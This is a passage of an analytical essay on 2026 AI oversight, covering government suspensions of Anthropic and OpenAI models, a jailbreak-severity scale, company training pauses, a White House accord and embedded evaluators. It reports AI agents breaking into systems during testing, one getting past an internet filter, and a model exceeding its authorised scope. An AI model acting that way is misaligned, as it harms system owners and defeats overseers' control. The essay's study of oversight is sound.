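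Over the next two weeks, Anthropic and the government negotiated. Anthropic trained a new classifier (a smaller AI system that detects and blocks risky requests) that stopped the reported technique in over 99% of cases. It also blocked harmless requests more often during ordinary coding. Anthropic says researchers from CAISI tested the old and new safeguards and found both extraordinarily strong. The government allowed some US organisations to use Mythos again on 26 June and lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, after 18 days. Users regained access to Fable the next day. Bove (2026) called this a "fragile truce" in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*.

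Anthropic also made commitments to the government. For models that advance the frontier in areas relevant to national security, it would give officials earlier access to the models and their safeguards. It would report significant jailbreaks quickly, provide staff and computing power for joint research, and work on a voluntary industry standard. With Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others, it began drafting a scale for the severity of jailbreaks, based on four questions:

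- How much more can an attacker do than with existing tools, including weaker AI models?
- For how many different offensive tasks does the technique work?
- How much human effort does it take to turn the technique into an attack?
- How easily can someone obtain it?

Such a scale would have made the June dispute easier to settle, because officials and Anthropic could have argued about a score. Anthropic promised to immediately begin deploying preliminary fixes for the most severe jailbreaks, but it didn't propose a score at which a company would have to withdraw a model. The first question relies on the same shifting baseline.

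Anthropic's requests are evidence that it was sincere. In its first statement, it said the government should be able to block unsafe deployments through a statutory process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". When it got its models back, it again asked for "strong regulation" that would apply equally to all frontier developers, though it could have dropped the subject if it had only wanted the restriction removed. Anthropic had also published its framework two days before the directive, so it didn't invent the distinction between a lawful process and an arbitrary one to get the restriction lifted.

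Anthropic's compliance is weaker evidence, since it had no lawful way to keep serving foreign users. Even the new classifier may show how badly the company needed officials' consent, because it accepted more false alarms to block behaviour it considered routine defensive work. Its autumn draft bill can also be read as self-interested, because leaving suspensions to a judge would probably have prevented a repeat of the June directive.

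### The delay of GPT-5.6

The restriction on OpenAI began less than two weeks after the one on Anthropic, and officials made a request instead of issuing a formal order. Quartz (2026) reports that the request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director and the Office of Science and Technology Policy, both in the White House. The offices wanted to test the security of GPT-5.6 before a wide release. OpenAI launched a limited preview on 26 June, reportedly with 20 partners, and Sam Altman told staff that the government was approving access customer by customer.

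Accounts differ on how free OpenAI was to refuse. Fortune (2026) quotes the company as saying it limited the preview "at their request" and reports that it described its situation as voluntary. But Tom's Hardware relays a claim from unnamed sources that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had called Altman to warn him against a public release without prior approval. According to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), after the restrictions ended, a White House official disputed that the administration had given OpenAI a "green light", saying no such permission was necessary. If officials were deciding which customers could use the model, it's hard to see how approval was unnecessary, so the episode supports Ball's description of the testing programme as licensing in practice.

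The stated concern was cybersecurity, but no public account gives a level of capability or risk that GPT-5.6 had exceeded. OpenAI pointed out that the standards called for in the executive order were unfinished. When the company released the model publicly on 9 July, 13 days after the preview began, the public still didn't know which test it had passed.

OpenAI accepted the delay but objected to the method. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) quotes a memo in which Altman told staff the arrangement was "not our preferred long term model" and promised to work with officials and industry on a more sustainable one. This matches OpenAI's June blueprint, which opposed a gatekeeper.

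A source also told Axios that OpenAI began working with the administration on the release before the order against Anthropic. If so, OpenAI wasn't only reacting to a competitor losing its best models. But Altman's reasons were partly commercial, since The Information reports that he told staff a staggered release was the best way to get the model to everyone as soon as possible. A company with no interest in public oversight would have made the same choice if it thought refusing would lead to an export order.

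When Altman proposed his international forum on 1 July, GPT-5.6 was still in its restricted preview. Officials had recently exercised power without published rules, and this had been costly for OpenAI. Unlike Anthropic, OpenAI didn't respond by asking for a statutory process for blocking models.

Google said on 21 July that it had given the government early access to its 3.5 Flash Cyber model, according to Forlini. Early access is a form of cooperation with a review, but it doesn't show how Google would react to an unfavourable result.

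### Limits the companies chose themselves

A month after the government lifted its controls, the main danger seemed to be what models did during developers' own testing. OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face during an evaluation in July, and Anthropic then confirmed three break-ins by its own models. The executive order's review would not have prevented these incidents, because it concerns access before a model goes to partners and doesn't restrict what a developer does with the model during testing.

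The companies responded with limits of their own. OpenAI announced in August that it had put a two-week pause on reinforcement learning intended for deployment. It says in *Path to Astra* (September 2026) that it also held back its largest planned reinforcement learning run until 28 August. Anthropic says in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (August 2026) that it halted external cyber evaluations and paused its higher-risk training environments for several weeks. Training environments are the simulated tasks on which a model practises during reinforcement learning.

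OpenAI paused again in September. The Press Trust of India reported that on 20 September an agent in a training run had got past a filter on internet access and queried an outside chatbot. OpenAI stopped that run and said it would pause all other training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models. The Associated Press instead linked the pause to summer incidents in which agents had probed US government websites. A few days later Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that OpenAI had shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which didn't reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests.

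| Restriction in 2026 | Who set the bar | Basis | Threshold made public |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5 and Mythos 5 suspended, June | Commerce Department | Export controls | None |
| GPT-5.6 delayed, June and July | White House offices | A request, reportedly with a warning from Lutnick | None |
| OpenAI's training pause, August | OpenAI | Its own decision after the Hugging Face attack | None reported |
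| Anthropic's pause of riskier training, August | Anthropic | Its own decision | None reported |
| OpenAI's wider pause, September | OpenAI | Its own decision after agents escaped controls | None, but it would resume once confident in added safeguards |
| GPT-6.1 Astra shelved, September | OpenAI | Internal tests | Reliably staying within authorised scope, with no pass mark reported |

Shelving GPT-6.1 Astra is the strongest evidence in OpenAI's favour. The company had planned the release, no official is reported to have demanded the change, and OpenAI earns nothing from a model while it is delayed. The training pauses also put OpenAI at a disadvantage in a close race. They support its September claim that it would slow down by itself when it considered a risk unacceptable.

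A company could have made all of these decisions for other reasons, though. Businesses don't want an agent in their systems that exceeds its instructions, so a model that does so reliably enough to worry its developer is a bad product as well as a dangerous one. Continuing the training would also have increased OpenAI's legal exposure. The June executive order directed the attorney general to prioritise prosecuting people who use AI to break into computers. Prosecutors would generally have to prove intent, which is difficult when a developer didn't ask for the attack, but easier if it keeps running the same training after several break-ins. California sued OpenAI in November. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that the state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, called the Hugging Face attack one of 80 incidents showing a "loss of control". The suit came too late to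 have caused the pauses, but OpenAI's lawyers could have foreseen something like it.

These motives are compatible with real concern for safety. More importantly, the pauses don't show whether a company would let a government decide. OpenAI chose when to stop and what would count as enough progress to resume. A developer willing to stop for its own reasons might still resist an official who wanted it to stop a week earlier.

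### The White House accord

On 29 September Trump and leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chip maker Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a two-page voluntary agreement. Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* describes its four layers of checks:

1. The company monitors its models' capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, including for cyber, biological and chemical dangers, and ensures that they don't hack into systems in unintended ways.
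2. An internal team checks that these controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses the controls.
4. An independent committee of the board receives the reports and oversees the fixes.

The accord creates no legal requirements. Trump called it morally binding and said AI companies should police themselves. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that there is no government-appointed auditor or common testing method, although the companies agreed to meet regularly to develop standards.

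The signatories covered training as well as deployment, which the June order largely left out. But the auditor has the narrow task of assessing whether the controls "are operating as intended", according to the wording reproduced in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026). If a company designs a monitor to catch half of all attempts by its agents to leave a test environment, and the monitor does so, the auditor could truthfully report that it works as intended. The accord leaves the company to decide whether catching half makes the risk acceptable.

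The companies' willingness to sign is weak evidence that they want governments to set thresholds, because signing required little of them, improved their relations with a president who had just dismissed their calls for regulation, and came after a summer of embarrassing disclosures. However, the accord includes a statement that it "may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations", and critics can hold the companies to a public promise. The accord also binds Google, at least morally, because Sundar Pichai signed it as chief executive, whereas Hassabis's essay was personal.

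### Have the companies let evaluators in?

Anthropic and OpenAI had already promised more than this. Amodei had committed to giving outside evaluators employee-like access, and Altman had pledged on 12 September to match that commitment.

By mid-October, Anthropic had largely kept its promise with one evaluator. Its *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that the company had started giving employee-like access to a team from METR, which would publish the results of its risk assessments. OpenAI followed on 16 November with agreements covering METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. The table compares METR's terms at Anthropic with Apollo's at OpenAI. Apollo's are among the most detailed that OpenAI's assessors have published.

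| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Team | Six people, with company hardware and office space | Six people for four months |
| Access | Roughly what Anthropic's own risk assessment teams have | Evidence on four agreed claims, for specific models and periods |
| What the company can withhold | Customer data, legally privileged information and model architecture | Information it can't share for technical, security or intellectual property reasons |
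| Publication | Anthropic can't veto findings but can require narrow redactions, which METR can publicly question | Apollo publishes its own conclusions, but OpenAI can limit the evidence it shows |

NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*, a Reuters report, adds that Anthropic's other evaluators had much less freedom. SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, was reviewing one chapter of a risk report and needed approval to publish. Reuters had also reported that both companies first sought significant control over what outsiders could publish because they feared leaks of trade secrets. Anthropic later became more open, according to a person familiar with the talks, and METR got better terms. The shift could reflect a sincere change of mind or a wish to avoid the embarrassment of a failed pledge.

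Six people is a small team for a company of Anthropic's size. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs says that large banks have teams of resident examiners and decades of practice. He expects METR to spend most of its time keeping up with internal documents, and says the real test is whether Anthropic adds evaluators as its models improve.

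OpenAI's programme falls short of what Altman promised. Apollo's claims concern whether models covertly work against their developers, such as whether training rewarded this and whether anyone could detect the reasoning behind it. These questions matter, but an employee can also notice problems that nobody thought to list. Apollo's evaluators can talk freely only to employees OpenAI has approved, although they can suggest others. The evaluators can't publish what an employee tells them unless OpenAI formally confirms it or they establish it independently. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety group Nightingale, also complained that no assessor could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) quotes her asking readers to imagine being an "employee" on those terms.

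Tomek Korbak, who had been OpenAI's technical contact for two outside investigations of the Hugging Face attack, called Altman's pledge an "awkward overpromise" that the company wanted to abandon quietly. OpenAI had fired him and two other safety employees, so he may have a grievance, but he also knew unusually well what investigators need. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of partners but agrees that the terms don't meet the pledge. He notes that OpenAI presented the programme as fulfilling the White House accord and didn't mention Altman's promise. The accord calls only for an independent assessment of a company's controls, which is much easier to provide than employee-like access.

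OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet and that it expects to deepen the relationships. Some of its terms support this, since METR can set its own priorities when it examines misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, and Apollo can tell readers when OpenAI has refused to confirm something. OpenAI also agreed not to withhold data merely because it is unfavourable, according to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*. Goodfire's role is closer to consultancy, since its main audience is OpenAI's own researchers. Mowshowitz cites a report that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion.

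Both companies choose their own evaluators, and neither has announced that a bad finding would stop a training run or a release. Apollo Research wrote in *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026), six weeks before its agreement with OpenAI, that embedded evaluations "may not amount to much" if their findings have little influence on decisions. If Apollo concluded that OpenAI's monitors would miss a model working against its developers, it could publish that conclusion, but OpenAI would still decide whether to keep using the model.
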